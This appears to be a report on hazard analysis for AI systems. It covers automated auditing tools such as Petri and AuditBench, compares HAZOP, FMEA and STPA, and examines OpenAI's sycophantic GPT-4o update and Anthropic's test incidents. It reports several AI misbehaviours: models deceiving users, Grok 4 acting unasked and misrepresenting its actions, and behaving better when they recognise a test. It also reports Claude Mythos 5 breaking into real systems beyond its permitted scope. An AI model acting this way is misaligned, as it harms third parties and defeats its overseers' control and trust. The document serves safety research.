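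Developers can do most of this work, including building the risk models and setting the thresholds, before the final training run, and Campos and colleagues recommend doing so to avoid delays later. Red teaming needs the actual model, however, so it happens when the company is closest to a release and has the strongest reasons to hurry.

The open-ended search is also the least detailed part of the framework. Campos and colleagues say it must explore the system systematically and recommend the 2024 system card for OpenAI's GPT-4o as a foundation, but they leave the procedure to developers. The early review could also discard harms that develop slowly. If a tester reports that the assistant told a lonely user "I'm always here for you", nobody is likely to order a risk model, because the sentence is kind and becomes worrying only when a user has heard it every night for six months.

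### Searching for unexpected behaviour

Red teaming of language models began with people typing prompts and reading the replies. Ganguli and colleagues described methods for it in 2022. But people can try only a limited number of conversations, and in 2025 and 2026 developers handed much of the work to AI agents.

Anthropic released a widely used tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. An audit runs as follows:

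1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", which describes in ordinary language what to investigate.
2. An AI model called the auditor invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
3. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for traits such as deception. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) counts 38 of these in the default settings.
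4. People read the transcripts that look most worrying.

The chat company might write a seed such as "Play a user who had a bad month in spring and has returned in a low mood. The assistant has notes from that month. See whether it treats them as current." The auditor could then try many versions of the conversation, with different notes, moods and ways of talking. In the experiments for *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor took up to 30 turns in each audit.

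#### What the searches have found

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds, and the runs drew out deception, attempts to subvert oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds. Two auditors each ran all 181, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and newer models mostly behaved better than their predecessors.

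Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that the model repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the user asked. The researchers could use the score to decide where to look, but they had to read the conversations to see how the two behaviours were connected.

Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out.

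#### How far to trust them

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic tried to make the scenarios more realistic by rewriting seeds and adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, the two changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But they also made the temptations in some scenarios harder to spot, and some models missed them, so a lower rate of bad behaviour could mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

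The scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring risk. As Anthropic points out, the absolute values depend on the number of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Comparisons seem more reliable. *When No Benchmark Exists* describes an experiment that compared ordinary models with versions that had lost their safeguards. With reliable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen Petri score for "concerning" behaviour was higher for the unsafe version than for the ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The chat company could use such a comparison to check whether an update had made the assistant worse, though perhaps not to decide whether it was safe enough.

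The auditor's own abilities limit what it can find, and its instructions affect the results in ways that are hard to predict. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor an external codebase and transcripts of the tested model's earlier behaviour. In some cases the codebase reduced the amount of target behaviour the auditor elicited, and the transcripts had no convincing benefit. If an audit finds no problems, the reason could therefore be how the auditor was set up.

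Researchers need models with known faults to measure what an automated search misses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference or a secret loyalty, that direct questions don't reveal. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools, and did best with tools that use other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone didn't help the agent, and its success depended greatly on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Behaviours learned from written documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and extra training the models not to reveal a behaviour made it harder to find. *AuditBench* is therefore useful for ranking tools, but it can't establish a general detection rate, because nobody knows which kind of implanted behaviour most resembles the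 faults that arise by accident.

#### How open-ended the search is

Anthropic's researchers come up with Petri's seeds by brainstorming broadly and drawing on real incidents, published research and conversations with colleagues. They deliberately include behaviours that may matter only for future models. The judge then scores traits that people also chose in advance. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a way to test "concrete alignment hypotheses", which suggests a search more for suspected problems than for unsuspected ones.

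Petri is still more open-ended than a fixed test with right and wrong answers, because the auditor can follow up on a strange reply and a human reader can notice something that no score covers. But if nobody writes a seed about lonely users, the auditor probably won't pretend to be one. A company could widen the search by writing several seeds for each category of a risk taxonomy and some for its empty cells.

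### Behaviours and interactions

All of these tools test a model's behaviour, meaning what it writes or does in a given situation. Many of the chat company's hazards also involve the people and rules around the model, which an analysis of the whole system is more likely to uncover:

| Hazard | What a model test could show | What a system analysis could show |
|---|---|---|
| Old notes | The assistant's replies are gloomier when it has the notes | Nobody has the job of deciding when notes expire |
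| Late flags | Nothing, if the test includes only the assistant | An update doubles the flags, and few reviewers work at night |
| Emotional reliance | The assistant rarely suggests talking to a friend | Managers treat longer conversations as a success |

A tester could use another model to play the review team in the simulation, but would have to decide how quickly the reviewers respond and when they start to skim. If the tester assumed a five-minute response time, the simulation would never produce a three-hour queue. Interviews with the night shift would be a better way to find such problems.

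The choice of methods can also leave out human error. In 2023 Koessler and Schuett excluded techniques for making people reliable at routine tasks, because no routine task at an AI company seemed able to lead to catastrophe if done badly. They added that companies should reconsider this if employees had to oversee a dangerous system. The chat company's reviewers already do this kind of oversight, although a mistake would cause less harm.

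System analysis is poor at predicting what a model will do. Analysts could not work out from a diagram of commands and feedback that Grok 4 would act without permission and then misrepresent what it had done. Once testers have found such a behaviour, though, analysts can add it to the diagram and trace its consequences. For example, if the chat assistant sometimes claims to have alerted a reviewer when it hasn't, the user may stop looking for help elsewhere, and the review team has no way of knowing that anyone is waiting.

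### Learning from use

Some hazards appear only after release. International guidance on AI risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, recommends using market data, incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and interviews with experts. A team can also go through a public collection of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database or the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and ask whether each one could happen with its own system. Because these incidents really happened, they are a good check on brainstorming that has become far-fetched.

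Voluntary reporting makes the numbers in these databases much less reliable than the individual cases. Suppose chat assistants cause 20 dramatic harms in a year and 2,000 quiet ones, such as a user slowly losing touch with friends. If people report half of the dramatic harms and one in 200 of the quiet ones, the database will contain ten of each. A company that set its priorities by counting reports would neglect the quiet harms, even though they are 100 times more common. The databases are also a poor guide to new features, since nobody can report an incident with a feature that doesn't exist yet.

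The chat company can learn more from its own service, which gives it flags, complaints, reviewers' decisions and figures on how long people spend with the assistant. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend monitoring after release for risks that people would understand but have overlooked. The late flags fit this description well, because someone only has to compare the time of each flag with the time of the reviewer's response to notice the delay.

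But these records are biased too. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations never see the crises that the classifier misses. Few people will complain that an assistant they like is taking up too much of their life, and users who have died can't complain.

To look for missed crises, reviewers could read a random sample of unflagged conversations, with strict limits to protect users' privacy. If they read 3,000 and find no missed crisis, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in 3,000, or one in 1,000. If the service handles 10 million unflagged conversations a day, up to 10,000 of them could still contain a missed crisis. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a single case. The company could make better use of reviewers' time by sampling more heavily where it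 suspects trouble, such as long conversations late at night, but the search would then depend partly on what staff already suspect.

Transcripts wouldn't reveal every case of emotional reliance, even if the company interpreted them perfectly, because a user may never mention that they've stopped calling their friends. The company would have to ask users, for example by surveying the same people every few months about how often they see others. It could then compare those who use the assistant heavily with similar people who don't. The answers would take months to arrive, and a company that ships several updates a month would have replaced the version it was studying many times by then.

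## How much each method finds: comparative studies

Measuring exactly what share of hazards a HAZOP or an STPA has found would require a complete list of them, which a company doing the analysis doesn't have. Researchers instead compare teams, compare methods, or check old analyses against later accidents. All three approaches show that a single analysis misses many hazards, and the choice of method seems to matter less than advocates of particular methods suggest.

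### Estimating hazards that nobody has listed

Ideally, a study would test whether fewer people get hurt after a company uses a method. But Potts and colleagues point out that it would be difficult to separate the effect of the analysis from everything else that affects safety.

Overlap between two lists is easier to measure. Suppose two teams at the chat company each list 40 hazards, and 20 hazards appear on both lists. Each team has found half of what the other found. If each list is a fair sample of all the hazards, each team has also found about half of the total, so the total is about 80. The teams have named 60 between them, which leaves about 20 unnamed. Biologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

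The estimate will usually be too low. Both teams will list the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the calculated total. The calculation also leaves out hazards that neither team could have found, such as those outside the scope they were given.

Researchers comparing hazard lists also have to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. One team might write "flags arrive late", while the other writes "too few reviewers at night" and "the classifier runs only at the end of a conversation". Two members of Potts's group independently matched a pair of hazard lists and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

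### Two methods in one clinic, and one method in two hospitals

Those lists came from a comparison of SWIFT with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, a team goes through a process step by step, or a machine part by part, and works out how each step or part could fail and what would happen as a result. Potts and colleagues used a health-care version of FMEA in a north London service where pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each method had a group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. The SWIFT group met for two hours and the FMEA group for six, including lunch.

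The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. Of the SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. The FMEA group gave its top rating to 12 risks that it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose and losing track of patients who miss appointments, had no match at all.

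Potts and colleagues estimated that the clinic had 190 risks in total, counting a partial match as half a match. Together, the two groups had named about 110 of these, or 58%.

Even 190 is probably too low. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. Both lists also largely omitted communication with other services, particularly family doctors, which earlier investigations of incidents at the clinic had identified as a key problem. The task diagram covered only work under the clinic's direct control, so the groups had little reason to discuss work done elsewhere. The chat company could make the same mistake if its diagram ended at the review team and left out the crisis line to which reviewers refer people.

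The experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people and the extra time. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) helps with this because it compares two teams that used the same method, FMEA. The teams, at two English teaching hospitals, each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into similar steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists.

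Each hospital team therefore found about a third of what the other found. In the clinic, where the groups used different methods, the figures were 32% and 37%. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but much of the disagreement in the clinic may well have come from differences between the people rather than the methods. For the antibiotics, the capture-recapture estimate is roughly 145 failures in total. The two teams together named 83, a little under 60%.

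The hospital teams also scored failures very differently, so they would have fixed different things first. An FMEA team usually rates each failure's severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings. Shebl and colleagues object that these ratings only rank failures, so multiplying them is meaningless. For example, a fairly mild failure that happens often (3 × 8 × 8) gets the same score, 192, as a serious one that happens less often (8 × 3 × 8).

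If teams miss different things, a company can gain a lot by combining their lists. At the clinic, the better single list covered 38% of the estimated total, and the two lists together covered 58%. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found something similar with another method, Net-HARMS. Individual participants did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly more valid.

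### STPA against older methods

STPA has performed best in some comparisons, though usually by a modest margin. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. In three groups of seven, the students analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used all three techniques, with two hours per task, and listed the software's safety requirements.

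| Technique | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of a full list that a method finds. But the three figures add up to 100%, which could happen with true recall only if no requirement was found with more than one technique. A safer reading is that each figure is a technique's share of a combined count. If so, the students produced about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took about a quarter longer, so their output per minute was only about 10% higher. STPA's lead in the types of requirement covered was smaller still. The results come from nine group reports by students with little experience of safety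 analysis.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found almost the same number of hazards with each method. They studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One analyst applied STPA and listed 22 hazards. Another, who hadn't seen those results, applied FMEA and listed 21. Sulaman and colleagues counted 13 hazards that both analysts found, nine that only the STPA analyst found and eight that only the FMEA analyst found.

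These counts depend on how finely each analyst divided the hazards. Two STPA entries each match two FMEA entries, so the 13 shared hazards on the FMEA list correspond to 11 entries on the STPA list. This leaves 11 STPA hazards without a match, not nine.

The two analysts also found similar types of hazard. The STPA analyst described causes in more detail and found some hazards in the interaction between components that the FMEA analyst missed. Neither found hazards caused by human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input. The comparison is therefore a poor test of how well STPA would work at the chat company, where many hazards involve reviewers, managers and users.

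Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that published comparisons of STPA with HAZOP often use experienced HAZOP teams, STPA beginners and very simple systems. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment, where most of the students were new to all three techniques.

Some comparisons don't measure what share of the hazards each method finds. For example, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, in which analysts consider how each function of a system could fail. It compares the analysis processes, their treatment of interactions and the criteria for requirements.

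*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, a variant of STPA for systems that learn from data, and reports that ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA did. DeepSTPA also covers decisions made during development and the detailed workings of the machine-learning component. Covering more of the system will almost inevitably produce a longer list of hazards, and the DeepSTPA analysis also took longer and was more complex. The result is still useful to AI developers because it suggests that what they include in the analysis may matter as much as the method.

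Analysts may not get the same results when they repeat an analysis. In one study, people applied STPA and two other systems-based methods on two occasions, and reliability was weak to moderate for all three.

### Checking analyses against what went wrong

Comparing an FMEA with reported incidents tests it without relying on what another team thought of. Shebl and colleagues compared the two hospital FMEAs with 22 incidents, reported by staff over three years, that involved the antibiotics. The teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59%. With so few incidents, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. Reported incidents also tend to involve common failures, which a team ought to find most easily, so the share for rare ones may be lower.

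Seven of the nine incidents that the teams missed were omitted doses, the type of failure that staff reported most often. This counts in favour of guidewords, because a HAZOP team would have applied "no" to the dose and an STPA team would have considered what happens when a nurse doesn't give it.

Expert HAZOP teams also miss hazards. Leveson describes a study of a fertilizer plant, where a highly experienced team had examined a carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation. The team produced 436 actions but did not notice that a valve supplying seal gas had to close whenever a unit called the methanator shut down. This oversight later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

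Researchers then had STPA experts who knew nothing about the fire analyse the same system, using only the design information available before it started up. Both teams identified physical problems such as a blocked valve, but the researchers concluded that the HAZOP had not adequately considered some other matters. Leveson calls this the most scientific comparison of the two methods so far. But the researchers chose a plant where a HAZOP had already missed something important, so the study was much more likely to expose gaps in HAZOP than in STPA. A fairer test would use several plants, chosen without regard to which method had failed there.

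People miss some hazards because they all share the same mistaken belief. At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, designers and operators thought that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst in a reactor. Earlier tests had supported this, but nobody repeated them when the catalyst's composition changed. In 2014 the two reacted during a restart, and the reactor exploded. A HAZOP team that shared this belief could easily have dismissed the reaction as not credible. The new catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, so reviewing those incidents might have corrected the mistake.

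Reviews of the process industry reach similar conclusions. Pasman and Rogers write in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks* that many accidents followed scenarios nobody had thought of in the original analysis, and that HAZOP represents human error and organisational failure poorly. They recommend searching accident databases for scenarios to add, and continuing to learn from near misses once a plant is running. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and warn that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness.

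People also overlook hazards that their industry already knows about. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (Carter and Smith, 2006) examined method statements, which describe how builders will do a job safely, from three British projects. It compared the hazards in each statement with those its writers should have identified from existing knowledge. The highest identification rates were 89.9% for a nuclear project, 72.8% for a railway project and 66.5% for a project that combined railway and general construction. At most 6.7% of the method statements included every hazard they should have.

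Staff can identify a high share of hazards on average and still produce few complete documents. If they have a 90% chance of spotting each hazard and a job has 20 hazards, they will spot all 20 only about 12% of the time. A list of known hazards is probably a better remedy for such omissions than a more imaginative search.

### Software and language models as hazard analysts

Engineers have tried to automate HAZOP since the late 1980s, at first with hand-written rules. According to Pasman and Rogers, one program, PHASuite, cut the time needed to study pharmaceutical batch processes by about half. Only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios produced by another program, HAZID, were correct and useful. Other developers claimed much better results, but nobody had tested all the tools on the same plants. The HAZOP pioneer Trevor Kletz was impressed by one of these programs in 1997, but he warned that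 a team may know about serious hazards that don't appear on a plant's diagrams.

Language models don't depend on hand-written rules in this way, and they can work from an ordinary description of a system. Researchers are applying them to STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) is about software that helps complete and track an analysis, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is about hazard analysis by a language model that also validates its own work. The HAZID figures are a poor guide to how well these tools perform, because current models are far more capable than the rule-based programs of the 1990s.

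A company deciding whether to rely on a language model would need to know what share of the experts' findings the model recovers, how many of the model's findings are false, and how many valid hazards it finds that the experts missed.

The share recovered could be misleadingly high if the test uses a published example, because the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI had this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra on known browser flaws. A company could avoid it by using an unpublished analysis of its own system.

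False findings are hard to count because a hazard that has never caused harm may still be real. When experts reviewed the "false alarms" in Dallat and Salmon's study, they found that some might be credible risks. An evaluator who marked every finding absent from the experts' list as false would penalise a model for identifying real hazards that the experts had missed.

Checking the new findings takes time. If a model listed 200 hazards for the chat company and experts needed five minutes to judge each one, they would spend almost 17 hours on the list. If only 10% of the entries were useful, they would get 20 hazards, some of which they would already know. The effort could still be worthwhile if just one of the new hazards might have killed someone.

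A model that checks its own analysis may miss the same things twice. Similarly, ten runs of one model might produce lists that overlap heavily because they come from the same model, and capture-recapture would then make the search look almost complete. It would be better to compare lists from different models, or from a model and a human team. Kletz's warning still applies, since a model can't take into account that few reviewers work at night unless someone has written it down.

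### What carries over to frontier AI

None of these studies compares a fixed risk list with an open-ended search on a frontier model. Most of them concern systems with a limited number of parts and a clear purpose, such as brakes, valves or a course of antibiotics. A general-purpose assistant has many more uses to examine, so two teams would probably disagree about it even more than the hospital teams did. A developer could easily test this by having two teams analyse the same product separately and measuring how much their findings overlap.

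The evidence is too limited to rank methods for AI. Studies of students analysing train doors give little evidence of how experienced analysts would do with a chat assistant, and the differences between methods were often small. Differences between teams are better established, which suggests that a developer with time for two analyses should give the second to new people, perhaps using a different method. The clinic's experience also suggests comparing the planned scope with past incidents before either team starts.

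A comparison between a fixed list and an open-ended search would be difficult to score. A team that can look anywhere will list more hazards outside the list's categories than a team confined to them, so counting hazards would show very little about which method works better. And a team that spends 500 hours on cyberattack might find one route to a disaster that matters more than 50 minor hazards elsewhere. A fairer trial would give both teams the same release and the same number of hours. Judges who didn't know which team had written each finding would then rate its severity, and researchers would check after a year which harms had occurred.

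Researchers could get quicker answers by planting faults. AuditBench does this with models that have hidden behaviours, and a similar test could use a whole product. For example, researchers could build a mock chat service in which nobody tells the release team how long flags have been waiting, then see which assessment teams notice. This would give a true detection rate, but only for the kinds of fault the designers thought to plant.

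## Harms that arose outside the listed categories

Harms that surprised a developer are a useful complement to planted faults, and the companies involved have described two recent cases in detail. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too eager to please, and starting that August, families sued the company over suicides. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection.

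### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the new version encouraged their doubts and anger and could push them towards rash decisions. AI researchers call this eagerness to please "sycophancy". Staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

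The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, though OpenAI also checked the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. No test measured sycophancy. Staff were studying emotional reliance, but this research wasn't yet part of the release checks. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the test scores were good, and a small group of users who tried the update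 liked it, so OpenAI went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy. People who enjoy hearing that they are right tend to approve of sycophantic replies, so OpenAI was partly judging the update by the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed what their lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) describe as the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. OpenAI published a post about its safeguards on the day of the filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From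 Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In that post, *Helping people when they need it most*, the company admitted that its systems had sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations and named long conversations as an area to improve.

More suits followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge granted a request to coordinate 12 of them (*Order Re*, 2026). Not all of the 12 concern deaths. The plaintiffs who made the request allege that ChatGPT's design fostered dependence through persistent memory, a human-like manner, sycophancy and round-the-clock availability. The order lets courts handle the shared issues together but doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

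In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two by people who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

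The number of lawsuits can't show how often ChatGPT contributes to a death. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, roughly OpenAI's figure for August 2025, that would be about a million people a week. In a group that large, some would die by suicide even if every reply were faultless. The conversations are better evidence, and the courts will have to weigh them case by case.

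### What OpenAI tested before and after

OpenAI changed its release checks twice in 2025, after the rollback and again in October:

| Subject | Before the April update | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Part of the standard safety tests | OpenAI added a set of difficult long conversations |
| Sycophancy | No test; some testers had doubts | OpenAI began adding tests and said that behaviour problems could block a release |
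| Emotional reliance | Research only | Part of the standard tests for future models |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Not in the standard tests | Part of the standard tests for future models |

The new tests showed much room for improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance, and from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health. The August version scored 87.4% on the existing test for suicidal intent, though the tests may differ in difficulty. OpenAI deliberately picked hard cases, so the scores don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, and another model graded the replies. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about emotional reliance found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable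 replies.

Psychological harm to users was not on the tracked list in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and it would have been hard to add under the framework's criteria, which favour sudden harm on a huge scale. Suicide was on a separate, more ordinary list of things OpenAI tested, but before the April update the company described those tests as checks on answers to questions about suicide. The plaintiffs allege that harm came about in a different way, in which a user becomes dependent over months of conversation and then stops confiding in other people. If they are right, a model could have answered direct questions about suicide well and still have contributed to a death.

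### The tests that reached real systems

Anthropic started looking for problems in its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

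All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside lab that supplied the test environment, had left the internet connection open, but the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published malicious software, which 15 real systems then ran.

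The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the tests live or reading the logs more carefully could have exposed the problem sooner.

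In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its assessment in September, after researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most serious incident, from points partway through its transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real had little effect on the model's actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had acted recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

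The harm therefore had two causes, an open connection and models that would use it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation would not solve the problem in tests that need internet access. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

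OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all list cyber capability in their frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no separate entry for it in July 2026, but the company had been running cybersecurity tests since February 2025. Those tests were meant to show how much damage a model could do after release. Anthropic's staff hadn't adequately considered that the tests themselves might cause damage. In July the company admitted that an exercise with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk".

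Anthropic had also never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and couldn't be solved within the permitted area. When it built a simulated version of this situation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated, because the test software tries to provoke bad behaviour. The results still suggest that the incidents weren't flukes, at least for Mythos 5.

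### Whether a hazard analysis would have raised them

For each case, all three safety engineering methods have a prompt that fits. The entries in the table below rely on hindsight, since anyone filling it in now knows what happened.

| Method | Sycophantic update | Open connection |
|---|---|---|
| PHA | A review of user complaints leads staff to list "the model agrees with a user in despair" | The prompt "operating modes" leads staff to consider tests with the safeguards off |
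| HAZOP | "More" applied to agreement: the model agrees too much | "As well as" applied to network traffic: the model reaches outside systems as well as the fictional target |
| STPA | The release team ships an update without feedback on how it affects users' wellbeing | Staff start a test when the connection is open, and nothing tells them that it is |

HAZOP depends on a stated intent, which general-purpose models often lack. In this case, OpenAI had stated one in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which already discouraged sycophancy. A team using HAZOP might therefore have found the deviation quite easily. It would have had more trouble finding the cause, because HAZOP examines deviations one at a time and the fault seems to have come from several changes acting together.

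STPA suits the open connection because two companies shared a false belief and neither had feedback to correct it. The reruns of Mythos 5 suggest that giving the model accurate information about its surroundings wouldn't have been enough, though an analyst who applied the same reasoning to the model might have concluded that it was. STPA does allow for a controller that behaves wrongly despite good feedback, but without testing the model, an analyst would have had little reason to prioritize this scenario.

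#### The case against these answers

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once you know it happened. It affects the table above. A HAZOP team could have chosen many parameters for a chatbot's replies, and "agreement" is in the table because of what happened in April 2025. Suppose a team had analysed the update beforehand and listed 200 hazards, including sycophancy, with time to investigate 20 of them properly. If it had chosen at random, it would have had a one in ten chance of investigating sycophancy. A real team would do better than chance by ranking the hazards, but it could have ranked sycophancy low because the trial users were happy.

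People can miss a problem even when they know what they are looking for. In its first review, Anthropic looked specifically for cases where models had reached the internet during tests, but it overlooked the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some testers had doubts about the new version. A hazard analysis would mostly have recorded what people at the company already knew. It might still have helped if a named official had then had to accept the risk, as in a military preliminary hazard analysis. But an official who saw good test scores and satisfied users could easily have accepted it.

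Anthropic had some warning too, because it had already described milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in earlier models. It also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure and stop. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released the version people preferred, which, as at OpenAI, turned out to be the more troublesome one. It now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake that probably made the model worse.

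Nobody at Anthropic seems to have had a comparable warning about the open connection, although one was available. The fourth incident to come to light was the earliest, from January 2026, and the other three date from April or later. If someone had read the January transcript promptly, Anthropic would have had about three months to close the connection before the next incident. This favours routine monitoring of tests over more brainstorming, because someone reading the logs wouldn't have had to imagine the hazard.

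### Missing categories and missing paths

When a risk list omits a category, there may be nobody responsible for acting on warnings about it. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance in April 2025, but no release depended on their results. OpenAI took until October to make emotional reliance a standard test, which involved defining unhealthy reliance, writing new test conversations and consulting more than 170 clinicians. It also had to accept that a problem with a model's personality could justify delaying a release.

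A missing path within a listed category is usually quicker to fix because the specialists, tests and budget already exist. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. By September it had added the new kind of exercise to its standard checks, along with monitors that can halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

A missing path to harm within a listed category is harder for outsiders to notice than a missing category. A critic can read OpenAI's list and ask why it doesn't include emotional reliance. But if a company reports that it has tested a model's cyber capabilities, the critic has no obvious reason to ask whether the test machines were connected to the internet. Adding more categories wouldn't have helped Anthropic, and adding "suicide" to OpenAI's ordinary tests didn't ensure that those tests covered dependence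 built up over months.

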